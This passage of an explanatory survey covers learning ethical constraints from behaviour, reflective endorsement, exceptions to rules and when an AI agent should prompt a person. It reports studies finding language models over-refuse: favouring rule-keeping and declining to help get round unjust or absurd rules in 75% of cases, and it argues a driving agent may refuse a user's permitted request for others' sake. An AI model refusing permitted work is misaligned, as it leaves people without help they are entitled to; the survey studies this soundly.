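Participants in this study judged photographs and comments, not their own conduct. They gave no demonstrations, and the researchers supplied the rules, so there was no constraint to infer. The size of the gap therefore can't be used to estimate how far a driver's log departs from her standards. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they accepted the rules.

The results do apply to an agent that learns what tailgating looks like from factual labels and then treats every case as a violation. It would probably question drivers in borderline cases that most people would let pass, so its rule may be too strict. A constraint learned from drivers' conduct may instead be too lenient.

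### Automatic choices and prejudice

Drivers who speed usually know it, but people can act on a prejudice without intending to. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than deliberate ones, and that algorithms trained on snap decisions can wrongly treat the prejudice as what users want.

Agan and colleagues tested whether automatic behaviour is the source of the bias by auditing two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed ranks posts, which people respond to fairly automatically, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. If the explanation is right, News Feed should be more biased, and it was. White users were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users were less likely to see posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected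 no such bias in the friend suggestions.

This is evidence from a working system, but the two algorithms differ in more than how quickly people respond. For example, they rank different things and may use different data. Failing to detect a bias also doesn't show there is none. Agan (2025), a registration with the same title, describes a randomised online experiment on the idea. An experiment can vary how automatically people choose while keeping the rest of the task fixed, which the audit couldn't do.

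Agan and colleagues treat slow, considered choices as the better guide to what people want. According to a research brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, they call these choices "preferences" as shorthand and accept that nobody can know for certain what a person truly wants. Deliberate choices can also be prejudiced, and a careful person may just be better at hiding their prejudice.

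*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general version of the mistake, in which an algorithm predicts one thing but its designers want it to predict another. For example, a program that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnoses she makes in the moment, but its designers want her reflective judgement. Constraint inference has the same problem when designers fit a penalty to someone's conduct and treat it as that person's standard.

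### A dispatcher and a flooded road

Suppose a dispatcher at a repair company repeatedly chooses which of two jobs to send a van to first. The jobs are equally urgent, profitable and far away, but one of them is in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. He picks the other job 19 times out of 20. The nominal rewards are equal, so the penalty comes entirely from how often he makes each choice:

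penalty for the district = ln(19/1) ≈ 2.94

or nearly nine minutes of travel time at three minutes per unit.

One of the company's drivers often chooses between two equally long roads, one of which is flooded. She takes the dry road 19 times out of 20, and the program gives the flooded road the same penalty of 2.94. The equation contains only the reward and the frequency of each choice, so it can't reflect the difference between a hazard and a prejudice.

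If the program took over the dispatcher's work, it would copy his treatment of the district. Even if a job there were six minutes closer than the alternative, the model would choose it only 28% of the time. An alerting agent that used the penalty as a standard could be worse, because it would not flag the 19 jobs he sent elsewhere but might flag the one he sent to the district.

More data could help separate the two cases. When the water drains, the driver should start using the road again, while the dispatcher would keep avoiding the district. But the program would need a record of the water level, and the comparison still wouldn't prove that the dispatcher was prejudiced. Perhaps the district has nowhere to park a van, and nobody recorded that.

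Comparing his quick choices with his slow ones would also help. Suppose he picks the other job 19 times out of 20 when the phones are busy, but only 11 times out of 20 when he has time to plan the next day's work. The penalty falls from 2.94 to ln(11/9), or about 0.2. This drop suggests that the larger penalty reflects habit more than considered judgement, though he may also take more care with the plan because his manager reads it.

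### Four remedies

Researchers can try to remove bad habits by choosing better demonstrators. In the highway benchmark, researchers did something similar by discarding demonstrations that broke the constraint, but they could do this only because they already knew the constraint. If a city discarded every trip above 70 mph, the program would learn a limit of 70 mph or less from the city's filter rather than from the drivers.

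A filter meant to exclude speeders can still admit some if it defines speeding loosely. In the survey by Steinbach and colleagues, 21% of drivers counted as non-speeders because they reported never speeding on any of the four types of road. But on highways, the researchers defined speeding as driving 15 mph over the limit that respondents expected. Someone who always drove at 80 mph where she expected a limit of 70 could count as a non-speeder, so a program that learned only from this group could still learn to allow 80 mph.

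Filtering the dispatcher's log is harder, because no single choice in it is obviously wrong. The company could learn only from dispatchers who send vans to the district as often as elsewhere. This assumes equal treatment is right, which is reasonable for a district but would make no sense for a road that dispatchers avoid because it is flooded.

Another option is to write some rules by hand and let the program learn the rest. The company could fix the penalty for the district at zero, but the program might then attach the penalty to something else. Suppose every job in the district requires crossing the same bridge, and no other job does. The log determines only the sum of the two penalties:

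penalty for the district + penalty for the bridge = 2.94

If the first is zero, the second becomes 2.94, and the program still avoids the district. To prevent this, someone has to decide which other features stand in for the district and which are real reasons to avoid a job. Written rules can also conflict with what people believe. In the speeding survey, 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit. These respondents may be wrong, but a designer who imposes the limit has to make that judgment.

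A third approach asks people to rank demonstrations instead of assuming they are all good. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), a person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says how far apart the groups are. Sorting takes much less effort than comparing every pair. For example, sorting 30 demonstrations into three equal groups gives the program 300 comparisons.

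The method adapts the Bradley-Terry model. If A belongs to a better group than B, then

probability of ranking A above B = exp(βR_A − m) / (exp(βR_A − m) + exp(βR_B))

R_A and R_B are the average rewards per step, including any learned penalties, and β controls how consistent the rankings are. The margin, m, makes the ranking harder to explain unless A is better than B by a large enough amount, so the program has to find penalties that separate the groups, and a larger margin requires a larger separation. If the person says that the gap between good and bad is twice the gap between bad and very bad, the researchers adjust the margins until the learned rewards match.

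In one simulated test, an agent crossed a plane containing two forbidden regions, with penalties of 10 and 100. The program received the objective and demonstrations sorted into three groups, but not the penalties. Other tests used a robot arm and two simulated walking robots. Papadimitriou and Brown report that their method inferred constraints of differing severity more accurately than existing methods did. The demonstrations came from trained programs, and the researchers knew the correct penalties.

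Ranking adds information that a log of behaviour doesn't contain. For example, a person could put highway trips at 70 mph in the good group, 80 in the bad group and 90 in the very bad group. The program would then penalise 80 mph even though most drivers choose it. But someone who thinks 80 mph is normal would put those trips in the good group, and the program would again learn to accept that speed.

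Ranking could miss the dispatcher's prejudice entirely. Each choice looks harmless on its own, since he has to choose between two equally good jobs. The pattern appears only across many jobs, so people would have to rank whole weeks of work and know which jobs were in the district.

Auditors can look for such patterns in the learned constraints. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, argue that algorithms have to be far more specific than human decision makers usually are, which can make discrimination easier to detect. The dispatcher may not know that he avoids the district, or may deny it, but a method that attaches penalties to named features would list the district with a penalty of 2.94. This is an advantage over methods that produce only a policy, although an auditor could still test a policy with pairs of jobs that differ only in their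 district.

An auditor who found both penalties of 2.94 would probably keep the one for the flooded road and question the one for the district. Since the numbers are the same, she would rely on what she knows about floods and discrimination. For speeding, her knowledge might not be enough, because people disagree about whether 75 mph is acceptable on an empty highway.

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend testing models against direct judgements of violations, collected for the setting where people will use the model. For the repair company, that would mean showing people a week of the dispatcher's choices and asking whether he treated the district fairly. The company would still have to decide whom to ask, and residents of the district might answer differently from other dispatchers.

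## What should count as endorsement, and can it be learned directly?

Endorsing a constraint could mean accepting it when asked, accepting it after careful reflection, or being able to justify it to the people it affects. A program can collect people's answers directly, but it can gather only indirect evidence of what they would accept on reflection. To learn whether they could justify a constraint to the people it affects, it also has to hear from those people.

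### Three standards for the late driver

The simplest standard is the driver's word, so if she says using the bus lane is wrong, she endorses the constraint. She knows more about her standards than a program that has data only on her car's position, and taking her word leaves her in charge of them. A researcher who overrules her in favour of what she "really" thinks may just be substituting their own view. But she may answer without thinking, and people's answers to moral questions can change within two weeks.

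Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives a reason to look beyond conduct and quick answers. People have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt describes an addict who takes a drug even though he wants his desire to refrain to be stronger than his craving. On this account, the late driver endorses the bus-lane rule if she wants her respect for it to outweigh her hurry, even on mornings when it doesn't.

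John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes reflection as a process of adjustment, which he calls reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgements, leaving out those she makes when she is upset or stands to gain, so the driver's verdict at ten to nine wouldn't count. She then looks for principles that fit those judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them and continues until they agree. This standard is attractive because it corrects for haste and ignorance while using the driver's own values.

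In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose a version of this process for designing algorithms. In their example, designers build an algorithm that allocates kidneys partly by patients' general health, which seems reasonable. When they test it, they find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. This conflicts with their judgement about fairness, so they revise the principle and test again.

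The remaining standard is agreement among everyone the driver's choice affects. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that people with a stake in that role have negotiated and agreed on. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues start from what affected people would agree to under fair conditions. This standard suits the bus-lane rule well because the rule protects bus passengers, and the driver's own approval can't settle what she owes them. People might also agree on different norms for a driver and her car's software, tolerating an occasional judgement call from the driver but wanting the software never to suggest one.

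The table applies the standards to four imagined drivers.

| Situation | What she says | What she would accept on reflection | What she could justify to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is late and doesn't know that cars leaving the lane hold up a full bus | Take the lane | Wait | Wait |
| She is late and, after long thought, still puts her time above the passengers' | Take the lane | Take the lane | Wait |
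| She has a badly injured passenger but has always said that rules have no exceptions | Wait | Take the lane | Take the lane |
| The lane carries one bus an hour, but using it means passing forty queuing cars | Wait | Take the lane | Probably wait, because the queuing drivers could object |

An agent that relied on what the driver says would not question her in either of the first two cases. An agent that relied on her view after reflection would question her only in the first of these, and one that relied on what she could justify to others would question her in both.

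### Objections to reflection and to imagined agreement

Reflection can end in different places. Suppose a driver believes both that nobody should take an advantage unless everyone else could take it too, and that it is absurd to queue beside an empty lane. Giving up either belief would make her views consistent. If she is equally sure of both, the one she gives up may depend on which she thought about first. Rawls left open whether reflection would lead everyone to the same principles. A person can also make a prejudice consistent with everything else she believes, so consistency doesn't show that her starting point was good.

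Norman Daniels replied in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979) that people should also test their views against rival moral theories and relevant facts. That would expose any judgement based on a false belief about the bus, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Researchers could vary the order in which drivers consider the arguments. If drivers reach the same view of the injured passenger in every order, that view is a good candidate for endorsement. If their view of saving six minutes changes with the order, they probably don't have a settled one.

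Another difficulty for Frankfurt's account is that a desire about a desire is still a desire. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked why it should represent the person any more than their other desires do. The driver's wish to be strict about bus lanes, for example, might be left over from a parent's nagging. Frankfurt later answered in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) that this question no longer arises once a person commits to a desire without reservation, but nagging can produce that kind of commitment too.

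Justifiability to others has a problem of its own, because the others usually aren't there to ask. Levine and colleagues suggest estimating what they would agree to, and offer this as one possible measure:

mutual benefit = gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person N

Each gain is relative to what that person would get without an agreement. Suppose that without one, everyone stays out of the lane. If the driver saves six minutes in an empty lane and nobody else gains or loses, the product is 6 × 0 × 0 = 0, so the measure gives no reason to allow it. If everyone would otherwise drive in the lane, the agreement is to keep cars out, which benefits passengers but may leave some drivers worse off. The answer therefore depends on which baseline someone chooses. Levine and colleagues acknowledge other possible tests, such as whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle.

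### Huckleberry Finn

When conduct and principle conflict, the principle can be at fault, although all of these standards can seem to imply that the conduct is. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses such a case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery but believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets out to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for escaped slaves ask about the man on his raft, Huck tells them the man is white, and he feels guilty afterwards.

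Bennett reads Huck as acting on sympathy, against a bad morality that he never stops believing in. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who felt some sympathy for the victims of the Holocaust but thought it his duty to suppress it. Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, though sympathies can also be wrong.

Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck has come to see, through his time with Jim, that Jim is a person like himself, although Huck could not put it that way. Jim's being a person is what makes helping him right, so Huck is responding to a moral reason even though he believes he is doing wrong.

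An alerting agent that relied on Huck's stated principles would have questioned him just as he was about to protect Jim. Huck does reflect on his choice, using the morality he grew up with, and he condemns himself. A defender of reflective endorsement could reply that he hadn't reflected well enough, and that Rawls's method lets a firm judgement about one person overturn a principle. But if better reflection means reflecting with a different morality, whoever specifies that morality has largely decided the result. Justifiability to others gives the right answer only if Jim counts as one of the people affected, which the law of Huck's time denied.

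Behaviour can therefore be evidence against a principle, as well as the other way round. Suppose a driver says nobody should ever enter a bus lane, but she pulls into one whenever an ambulance is behind her, and feels guilty each time. A program that recorded only lane use would count these trips as lapses. If it also recorded the ambulance, it could show her the pattern, and she might revise her principle. If she used the lane when she was late for a meeting, that would be weaker evidence against the principle. The program could find either pattern, but it would need a moral assumption to treat ambulances as a better reason than meetings.

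### When breaking a rule is not a lapse

People can endorse a rule and also approve of breaking it. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, Awad, Levine, Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and colleagues asked people when it is acceptable to jump a queue. For example, a deli customer might cut in because he dropped his spoon, wants more tap water, or wants to buy another soda. The researchers coded whether each person cutting in wanted the main service the queue was for, such as buying something at the deli. This didn't explain participants' judgements well, so they weren't simply using the rule "you may cut in if you don't want the main service".

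Participants also rated, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off several people would be, including the person cutting in and the first, middle and last people in the queue. The moral judgements correlated most strongly with participants' ratings of what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. The researchers interpret this as a form of reasoning about agreement, since it tests whether someone is claiming a privilege that others couldn't share. But a correlation can't show that this reasoning produced the judgements, because people may have rated the consequences to fit a verdict they had already reached.

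The same question distinguishes two uses of the bus lane. If every driver who was six minutes late used it, the lane would fill up and the buses would stop, but hardly anyone would notice if every driver with a badly injured passenger did.

The researchers found that ratings of how much the person cutting in would benefit had no effect on the judgements. In a soft constraint, by contrast, a large enough gain to the agent outweighs the penalty. The study therefore suggests that some exceptions depend less on how much the rule-breaker gains than on how much the exception burdens others. But the scenarios included a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar, and the obvious reason to make that exception is the benefit to the customer, so the ratings may not have captured everything people cared about.

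The researchers conjectured that asking about consequences before or after the verdict made no difference because people had already considered the consequences. But the test could easily have missed a modest effect, because each participant saw only one of the three settings, leaving about 50 people per order in each. If opinion was evenly split, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a real shift of 10 points would usually go undetected. The researchers describe their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right rather than what is right.

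*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tests whether language models can predict such judgements with 148 cases about three rules: 66 about cutting in line, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property and 28 about jumping into a summer-camp pool. The researchers invented the pool rule so that people would have to reason from its stated purpose.

| Case | People who would allow it |
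|---|---|
| Skipping an airport queue for a flight that leaves in three hours | 5% |
| Skipping a deli queue because of a diabetic's urgent need for sugar | 88% |
| Breaking all of a neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| Painting over a neighbour's mural because a stranger will otherwise kill one's son | 87% |
| Making a big splash when the pool rule protects art from water | 32% |
| Jumping in to escape a bee when the pool rule protects an art class from noise | 70% |

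Jin and colleagues reduced each case to a yes or no for scoring. A model gets full marks for allowing the child to escape the bee, although three people in ten would not allow it. It also gets full marks for answering no to both the splash and the airport passenger, although people were nearly seven times as likely to allow the splash as the passenger.

### How language models handle exceptions

The models Jin and colleagues tested in 2022 did badly. When InstructGPT gave a verdict directly, almost 99% of its errors were failures to allow an exception. The researchers then asked it about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose, which raised its F1 score, a measure that balances missed exceptions against false ones, from 54% to 64%. Its accuracy was then 66%, compared with 61% for always answering "no".

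Those scores are far out of date, and the newer evidence comes from other tests. Levine and colleagues gave four 2025 models (o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule, such as opening a colleague's protected file when the colleague couldn't be reached. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. The models often got these cases wrong when told to apply simple rules, were reasonably accurate with no guidance, and were nearly perfect when told to simulate a negotiation between the people affected.

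But the researchers labelled the cases themselves, according to what would benefit everyone, and the negotiation prompt told the models to work that out. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models could apply a contractualist standard on request, not that most people would agree with the answers.

By default, newer models tend to favour keeping a rule over breaking it. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 19 of 22 models favoured keeping the rule in basic scenarios, and for most developers the newer releases did so more strongly. Adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most models towards breaking it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models from seven families declined to help in 75% of cases where someone wanted to get round an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule. However, a model can refuse to help without judging that the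 rule should stand, and the models often discussed what was wrong with it.

Training can change these defaults. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), OpenAI models moved closer to people's decisions after training on only 50 examples that included people's explanations as well as their verdicts. But a model can match the majority view without reflecting how much people disagree. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that, in dilemmas about self-driving cars, larger models agree with people's overall preferences but express them in an almost all-or-nothing way, while people's answers are more graded.

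These tests also leave out a difficult step, which is noticing the details that matter morally. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They judged that only one required a model to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. A test question states that the passenger is injured, which an agent in a car would have to notice for itself. They also found that only three papers tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information, such as whether anyone in the car was hurt.

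### Asking for judgements and reasons

A program can ask people what they think and why, instead of inferring endorsement from their conduct. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through conversation. It shows a person varied examples of an agent's behaviour and asks for comments. A language model then guesses which features the person is using to judge the behaviour and suggests others to consider. The person responds and can revise the earlier comments. Next, the system asks about the example it is least certain how to classify. It uses the whole conversation to predict the person's verdicts on new examples.

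In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples in a shared orchard behaved "respectfully". Each person labelled 50 examples after a reflective dialogue. The system's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a similar system without the dialogue (chance is 50%). In the second study, nine people answered questions about dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the figures were 65% and 53%.

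Ordinary machine learning gave mixed results. With 30 labelled examples per person, a separate small neural network for each participant reached 59% in the orchard, and a shared one reached 48%. On the car dilemmas, the same kind of network did better than the dialogue, reaching 79% when trained on one person and 77% when trained on everyone. The dialogue needed only four examples per person in the orchard and six for the car. It seems most useful when people disagree and there are few examples. But the conversation took participants longer than labelling all 50 examples, averaging about 16 minutes in the orchard study and 18 in the car study.

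The improvement may have occurred because the conversation drew out views that participants already held, or because it gave them new ones. Seven of the 21 orchard participants went back to revise their comments, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions shaped some people's definitions of respect. Participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so a system with a record of the conversation had an advantage in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could randomly vary the suggestions and ask participants again a few weeks later.

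Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman use a different procedure in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot asks a participant how a language model should respond to a difficult question, then asks what the participant would pay attention to when choosing. It writes up the answer as a "values card". For a bus lane, one card might list signs that people at the stop are waiting in the rain, and another might list signs that a passenger needs help.

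Participants then see pairs of values, each with a story about someone who moved from one value to the other, and say whether that person became wiser. Their answers form a moral graph, in which each arrow leads from one value to another that people considered wiser in a particular situation. An arrow can therefore apply to emergencies but not to ordinary mornings, a distinction that a single penalty for using the bus lane can't make. Values with many incoming arrows rank highest.

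The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. Of the participants, 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the procedure, not whether the resulting values were right or whether participants still held them later. Both methods also depend on a language model to put people's reasons into words, so people may endorse a well-phrased reason that isn't quite the one they had.

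### Whose endorsement counts?

Asking more people doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that designers can't avoid moral choices by combining everyone's views. Someone still has to make moral decisions about whose views count, how to collect them and how to combine them.

Suppose five drivers would set the bus-lane penalty at four minutes and four bus passengers would set it at 20. The median of the nine answers is four minutes, so the late driver may use the lane to save six. The mean is about eleven minutes, so under that method she may not. If only the drivers are counted, the median and the mean are both four minutes, and she may use it. If all nine are counted but one passenger holds a hard constraint, with an infinite penalty, the median stays at four minutes but the mean becomes infinite,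 so using the mean lets that passenger decide for everyone.

Designers who collect people's reasons must also choose the stage at which to combine their views. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish between evaluating the morally relevant features of each option and classifying the options as permissible or not, and either stage can be used. The choice can reverse the result, a puzzle about group decisions known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three people agree that the driver may use the lane only if the delay to buses is trivial and her reason is good enough.

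| | Is the delay trivial? | Is her reason good enough? | May she use the lane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bus passenger | Yes | No | No |
| Cyclist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even though everyone in the group is consistent, she may use the lane if the designers combine the reasons, since both conditions then hold, but not if they combine the verdicts.

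Defenders of aggregation can reply that people who disagree about an outcome may still accept a fair procedure for reaching it, as most participants in the moral-graph study did. That is a good reason to let people help choose the procedure, but it doesn't settle who should take part. For example, a company that surveys only its customers about bus lanes leaves out most bus riders.

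## When should an agent ask a person to reconsider?

An agent should ask a person to reconsider when asking is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. That depends on how likely she is to endorse what she is about to do, how bad a mistake would be, how reliable her answer would be, and what will happen if the agent stays silent.

### The case for alerts

Loreggia and colleagues argue for alerts on the grounds that people find it hard to choose between a goal and an ethical or safety constraint. People may see a breach as a failure to live by their principles, and a machine that predicted the breach could warn them beforehand. The researchers hope that predicting people's choices could help them choose better and be more satisfied with what they chose, but they built and tested only the predictor.

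The argument works well for slips, such as pulling into the bus lane in a temper. It works less well for a driver who has an injured passenger and has decided that getting help matters more than the rule. The program may correctly predict that she will enter the lane, but she isn't making a mistake.

Even a good predictor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a driver enters the lane on 5% of her trips, and a program predicts 90% of those entries but wrongly predicts an entry on 10% of her other trips. In 1,000 trips, it would alert her 45 times when she was about to enter and 95 times when she was going to wait anyway. Each false alarm takes her attention and might give her the idea of using a lane she hadn't noticed.

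An alert also has to come early enough for the person to act on it. An agent can warn about a forbidden action just before it happens, but it has to warn about a forbidden situation while the person can still avoid it. The car approaching the bus-only gate at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. If the driver takes two seconds to understand the alert and brake, she travels another 40 metres, so the alert has to come at least 65 metres from the gate. At that distance, she may have been about to brake anyway.

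### An agent that acts and an agent that advises

An agent that drives the car can enter the lane, wait in the queue or ask. An adviser watching a person drive can only prompt her or stay silent. If it stays silent, she does what she was going to do.

The numbers in the following illustration are invented. The agent puts the chance that the driver would endorse entering the lane on this trip at 0.3. Entering when she wouldn't endorse it causes a loss of 10, waiting when she would have endorsed entering causes a loss of 4, and asking costs 1. If the agent is driving, its expected losses are

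loss from entering = 0.7 × 10 = 7

loss from waiting = 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

loss from asking = 1

so it should ask. This assumes that she always gives the answer she would endorse on reflection. Suppose instead that her answer is wrong 14% of the time, which is about how often people departed from their usual answers to the harder kidney questions. A wrong "yes" leads to a breach she doesn't endorse, and a wrong "no" leads to needless waiting:

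loss from asking = 1 + 0.14 × (7 + 1.2) ≈ 2.15

The agent should now wait without asking. With these losses, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 2.4% of her answers are wrong.

The adviser faces a different choice because it cannot default to waiting in the queue. If the driver is about to enter the lane, silence leads to a loss of 7 and a prompt to a loss of 2.15, so the adviser should prompt her, even though her answers are no more reliable than before. If she is already waiting, silence leads to a loss of only 1.2, so the adviser should leave her alone.

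The figure of 2.15 assumes that she reconsiders whenever the adviser prompts her. The prompt has less value if she sometimes ignores it and enters anyway, but it is still worthwhile here if it makes her reconsider more than about 17% of the time. Experiments on real prompts can show whether that rate is realistic.

Her decision to enter is also evidence about what she endorses. Suppose 90% of drivers who would endorse entering on such a trip do enter, compared with 20% of those who wouldn't. Once the adviser sees her signal, the chance that she would endorse entering rises from 0.3 to 0.66 (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14)). The expected loss is then 3.4 from silence and 1.85 from a prompt, so the adviser should still prompt her, but the case for doing so is weaker. If the chance were above about 0.83, the adviser should stay silent.

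The agent can't estimate this probability from the driver's habits alone, because she may regret them on reflection. Questions about past trips, asked when she isn't driving, would give a better estimate, and they would distract her less than a question in traffic.

### Irreversible harm and harm to others

The table changes one loss at a time and keeps the other numbers the same, including the 14% rate of wrong answers. An agent that is driving can choose any of the three options, but an adviser watching someone about to enter the lane has to compare entering with asking.

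| Situation | Enter | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | 7 | 1.2 | 2.15 |
| An unendorsed breach does lasting damage (loss of 100) | 70 | 1.2 | 10.97 |
| The driver can easily reverse the breach (loss of 1) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.27 |
| Waiting endangers an injured passenger (loss of 100) | 7 | 30 | 6.18 |

When a breach would do lasting damage, an agent that is driving has more reason to wait, because one wrong "yes" could cause that damage, while an adviser has more reason to speak, because a prompt reduces the expected loss from 70 to about 11. When the driver can easily pull back out of the lane, a prompt adds more loss than it prevents.

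Waiting can also do irreversible harm. With an injured passenger in the car, waiting is by far the worst option, and asking is slightly better than entering. But if asking delayed the car and carried a penalty of 2 instead of 1, entering would be better, and a rule of always asking before a breach would be a mistake.

These calculations count only what the driver herself would consider a loss. Bus passengers lose time when a car blocks their bus, whether or not the car's driver endorses blocking it. An adviser can tell her that a full bus is behind her, which may change what she endorses. If she knows this and still wants to enter, prompting her again is unlikely to protect the passengers. An agent that is driving can refuse to enter. Her permission doesn't settle whether the agent should enter, because she can't consent for the passengers.

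### What could trigger a prompt?

One possible trigger is a conflict between the objective and the constraint, when the policy for arriving quickly would take the bus lane and the policy that follows the rules would stay in the queue. An orchestrator already compares the two policies, so it could easily detect the conflict. But the policies conflict whenever the late driver passes an open stretch of bus lane, so an agent that prompted her every time would soon annoy her.

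Asking only when the options seem closest doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the lane saves ten minutes and the agent knows that her penalty is exactly ten minutes. The options are equally good, so asking would gain nothing. Now suppose her penalty is equally likely to be two minutes or 18. Entering would leave her either eight minutes better off or eight minutes worse off by her own standard. Either choice has an even chance of being worse than the other by the equivalent of eight minutes, so a reliable answer is worth four minutes on average. A conflict therefore justifies a question only when the agent is unsure of the constraint and the answer could make a real difference.

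Another reason to ask is that the driver has departed from her usual practice. Entering the lane is surprising and may be a slip if she has used it on only one of her last 500 trips, but it is normal for her if she uses it on one trip in seven. People depart from their usual choices more often when they find the options nearly equal, so an unusual choice between such options is weak evidence of a mistake.

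An agent that asks a person to reconsider whenever she departs from her usual practice will miss her bad habits, because they are part of that practice. It can also question some of her best decisions. A driver who always follows a rule will break it when she has an injured passenger, and that is a bad time to distract her. The agent could check for signs of an emergency first, but only if someone had thought to give it that information.

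### Measuring uncertainty about a constraint

An agent that asks when it is unsure of a constraint needs to measure its uncertainty. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user choose how confident to be that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one.

The paper illustrates its method with a driver changing lanes. Some fraction of people would judge the manoeuvre safe, but that fraction is unknown, so the program represents its possible values with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Earlier Bayesian methods used the average of their distributions, whereas this one uses a cautious estimate that the true fraction should exceed with the chosen confidence.

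In the simplest case, n demonstrations all count fully in favour of the manoeuvre and none count against it. The estimate is then

cautious estimate = (1 − confidence)^(1/(n + 1))

| Demonstrations in favour | Average estimate | Cautious estimate, 50% confidence | Cautious estimate, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 87% | 63% |
| 9 | 91% | 93% | 79% |
| 99 | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Four demonstrations support 90% confidence only that at least 63% of people would judge the manoeuvre safe. With 99 demonstrations, choosing a different confidence level hardly changes that percentage. In the full method, a neural network compares the manoeuvre with each demonstration to determine how much that demonstration counts for or against it.

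Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. At 70% confidence, the learned policies should break the true constraint on no more than 30% of runs. They met this standard for four of the robots but not for the fifth, which had to balance a pole. The other methods also failed on that robot. In a separate test with a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward, because the robot also avoided things that the true constraint allowed.

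To check whether they have enough demonstrations, researchers choose a confidence level and a target reward, then train a policy under the learned constraint. If the policy's reward falls short of the target, the constraint may be too strict because it was learned from too few demonstrations. Adding more can loosen the constraint at the same confidence level. In the walking robot test at 80% confidence, reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 300, and violations still ended below 20%.

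Subramanian and colleagues use this to decide when to collect demonstrations, but an agent could adapt it to decide when to question someone by learning a constraint at two confidence levels. Suppose the minimum gap to the car in front is 15 metres at 50% confidence and 25 metres at 90%. A driver who leaves 30 metres satisfies both constraints, and one who leaves 10 breaks both. A driver who leaves 20 metres satisfies only the first, so the agent is uncertain whether she is breaking the true constraint, and a question might resolve that.

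A program can assign high confidence to the wrong standard. The method assumes that the demonstrators never make mistakes, so a long log of speeding drivers would only increase its confidence that their speed is acceptable. Subramanian and colleagues define safety by what people would judge safe, but the program estimates those judgements from demonstrations without asking anyone.

### Three kinds of nudge

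An agent also has to decide how to intervene. Several of the researchers who developed MESC-IRL and ran the Mechanical Turk study helped propose a framework for this in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023). In the framework, called FASCAI (Fast and Slow Collaborative AI), a controller decides how a machine should present its recommendation to a person. The machine can nudge her, steering her towards a choice without ruling out the others.

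The framework calls fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2, terms popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. To nudge System 1, the machine gives its recommendation before the person has time to form a view. This relies on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. To nudge System 2, the machine waits until she has made an initial decision, then shows its recommendation and lets her change her mind. Ganapini and colleagues expect a conflict between the two answers to make her think harder.

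The remaining nudge is meant to prompt metacognition, a person's assessment of her own thinking. After she makes an initial decision, the machine tells her how confident it is in its recommendation and how well it has done before, and asks whether she would like to see the recommendation. To answer, she has to consider how sure she is of her decision.

The controller chooses between these nudges according to the machine's confidence and whether the machine or the person has performed better on similar problems.

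| Machine's confidence | Machine has performed better | Person has performed better |
|---|---|---|
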